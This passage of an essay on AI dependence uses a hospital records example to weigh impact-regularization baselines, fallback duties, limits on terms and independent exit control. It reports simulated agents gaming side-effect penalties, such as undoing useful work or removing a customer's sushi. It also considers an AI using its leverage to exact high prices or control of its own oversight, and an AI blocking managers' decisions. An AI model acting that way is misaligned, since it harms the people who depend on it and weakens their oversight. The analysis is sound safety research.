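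They could afford the gamble because they could rebuild. If rebuilding were impossible and they had to pay 200 a year for the remaining seven years, their total would be 1,520. Adopting would still be the better choice for *q* up to about 54%, but those who lost would be 520 worse off instead of 20. An economy where nobody remembers how to farm is much worse off than either hospital.

The managers may also know far less than the AI about what it will ask for in the fourth year, and they may rely on it for their forecasts. The objection is fair to managers who ignored an obvious risk. But a safety rule should protect people who can't predict what a more capable system will do, because they are the most likely to need it.

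### Comparing with a world without the AI

One way to repair the rule is to judge an AI's terms against an earlier situation as well as against refusal. Researchers faced a similar choice of baseline when they tried to stop AI agents from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent a penalty for making the world different from a baseline:

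total reward = task reward − *β* × *d*(actual state, baseline state),

where *d* measures the difference and *β* sets how much it matters. They compared three baselines, which the table applies to the hospital's fourth year.

| Baseline | Situation used for comparison | Hospital's cost | Renewal at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the AI arrived | 100 | 100 worse |
| Inaction | The world now if the AI had never acted | 100 | 100 worse |
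| Stepwise inaction | The world if the AI does nothing this time | 300 | 100 better |

The first two baselines can differ. If clerks' wages had risen and keeping records by hand would now cost 130, the inaction baseline would be 130, while the starting state would still be 100. Using the starting state can also lead an AI to resist changes it didn't cause. In one simulation, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry customer wouldn't eat it.

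The stepwise baseline matches the provider's defence that it could simply have left. Krakovna and colleagues admit a flaw in this baseline. If an AI is driving along a winding road and does nothing, the car crashes. Spilling coffee in the car is no harm compared with a crash, so the AI gets no penalty for it. The hospital is in a similar position at the renewal, because the provider would get no penalty for any harm smaller than the harm of leaving.

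Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe another problem with the stepwise baseline. An agent leaves a house to go shopping, and if it doesn't close the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase. If the stepwise baseline takes account of delayed effects, the agent gets its penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to prevent that. A baseline that goes back to the start does give it a reason. Similarly, once the hospital's staff have gone, an AI with a stepwise baseline has no reason to help train new ones.

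A rule using the inaction baseline flags the price of 200, while one using the stepwise baseline allows it. But the inaction baseline can also lead an agent to undo its own useful work. In the 2018 simulations, an agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. It took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent and the baseline penalised departures from that outcome. A records system with the same incentive might collect its fee and then scramble the files it had put in order. Penalising only irreversible losses stopped the simulated agent from putting the vase back. However, people sometimes want an agent to undo what it has done, such as by closing a door it opened. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, concluded that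 existing baselines either allowed both kinds of undoing or prevented both.

Lindner and colleagues also point out that an AI may take over a car that is already moving, which would crash even if the AI had never acted. A new provider could also take over a hospital that had lost its staff under an earlier provider. Its inaction baseline would be 300 from the first day, and it could charge 200 without making anyone worse off. This matches Zimmerman's verdict on the second factory owner, but it doesn't help the hospital.

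Over a long period, the baseline may also become too low to protect anyone. Suppose an AI has run the economy for fifty years and made it ten times as productive. It could keep almost everything it had added and still leave people a little richer than they would have been without it. By then, nobody could say with much confidence what the world would have been like without the AI.

### Keeping the alternatives alive

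A duty to preserve fallbacks would address the cause of the problem more directly. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) suggest a way to implement it. Their agent expects to receive another, unknown task later, and it earns extra reward for keeping as many possible tasks achievable as it can. Breaking a vase would reduce that reward, because the agent could no longer put flowers in the vase if asked. In a puzzle with three boxes, agents without the extra reward caused three side effects per game. An approximate version of the method cut this to about one.

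The grid worlds were very simple, and the reward depends on what the agent itself could still do. The provider's system might be able to handle every record the hospital will ever create, while nobody else can handle any of them. To protect people, the AI would have to consider what they could do if it stopped.

Such a duty would have prevented the disaster in the stopped economy. An AI that took over farming would have to leave enough working farms, seed and trained people for the rest to recover, and perhaps hold regular drills in which it did nothing. But reserves are expensive. If the hospital kept its whole department as well as the system, it would pay 140 a year, more than it paid before. Keeping only a few clerks would be much cheaper, but the provider could still ask for nearly 200.

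It is also unclear what the AI should do if the managers want to dismiss every clerk. In another of the 2020 simulations, an agent designed to keep future tasks possible took the customer's sushi away. The researchers corrected this by ignoring tasks that would have become impossible even if the agent had done nothing. That wouldn't settle the hospital's case, because without the AI the clerks would have stayed. An AI under a strict duty to preserve fallbacks might therefore try to block the dismissals, even though that decision belongs to the managers. It seems better for the AI to warn them and for a regulator to require reserves, at least for services that people need to stay alive.

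### Limits on what an AI may ask

A third repair is to limit the terms. For the hospital, a cap of 60 on the renewal price would be enough.

For an AI that runs a large part of the economy, limits on what it may accept in return for its services may matter more than limits on how much. A rule could forbid it to accept control of the police, the courts or its own oversight, however willing people were to give it. This resembles Walzer's blocked exchanges, and it would also prevent some deals that people would be glad to make. For example, a town might reasonably want an AI to decide its parking appeals, and the rule would need an exception for that.

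Somebody also has to know what the service costs, and the AI may be the only one able to work that out. A limit on terms doesn't prevent an AI from stopping the service, since it can obey the limit by making no offer. The limit therefore has to come with a duty to continue the service for a while on the old terms.

### Taking the exit out of the AI's hands

An AI or its provider might break any of these rules, so it would be safer if somebody else controlled what happens when the service ends. An independent body could hold a working copy of the hospital's system, and the records in a form other systems can read. It could also have the right to run the copy if the provider stopped the service or asked too much.

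Suppose the body could do the work for 50 a year. Refusing would then cost the hospital 50 instead of 300, so the provider could charge at most 50, which is still 30 above its running costs. Nobody would have to calculate a fair price or imagine a world without the AI. The arrangement would also work if the provider went bankrupt or left out of spite, when a promise would be worth little.

Providers would dislike handing over copies, and might invest less in systems they couldn't fully control. The body would need staff who understood the system, and would have to guard the copy against theft. It would also gain much of the power it had taken from the provider. If it could choose which hospitals to rescue, they would depend on its goodwill instead of the provider's, so it should have to serve any hospital that met published conditions.

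Copies are less useful if the AI itself decides to stop, because a copy may make the same decision. The body would then need a different system, or people who still knew how to do the work.
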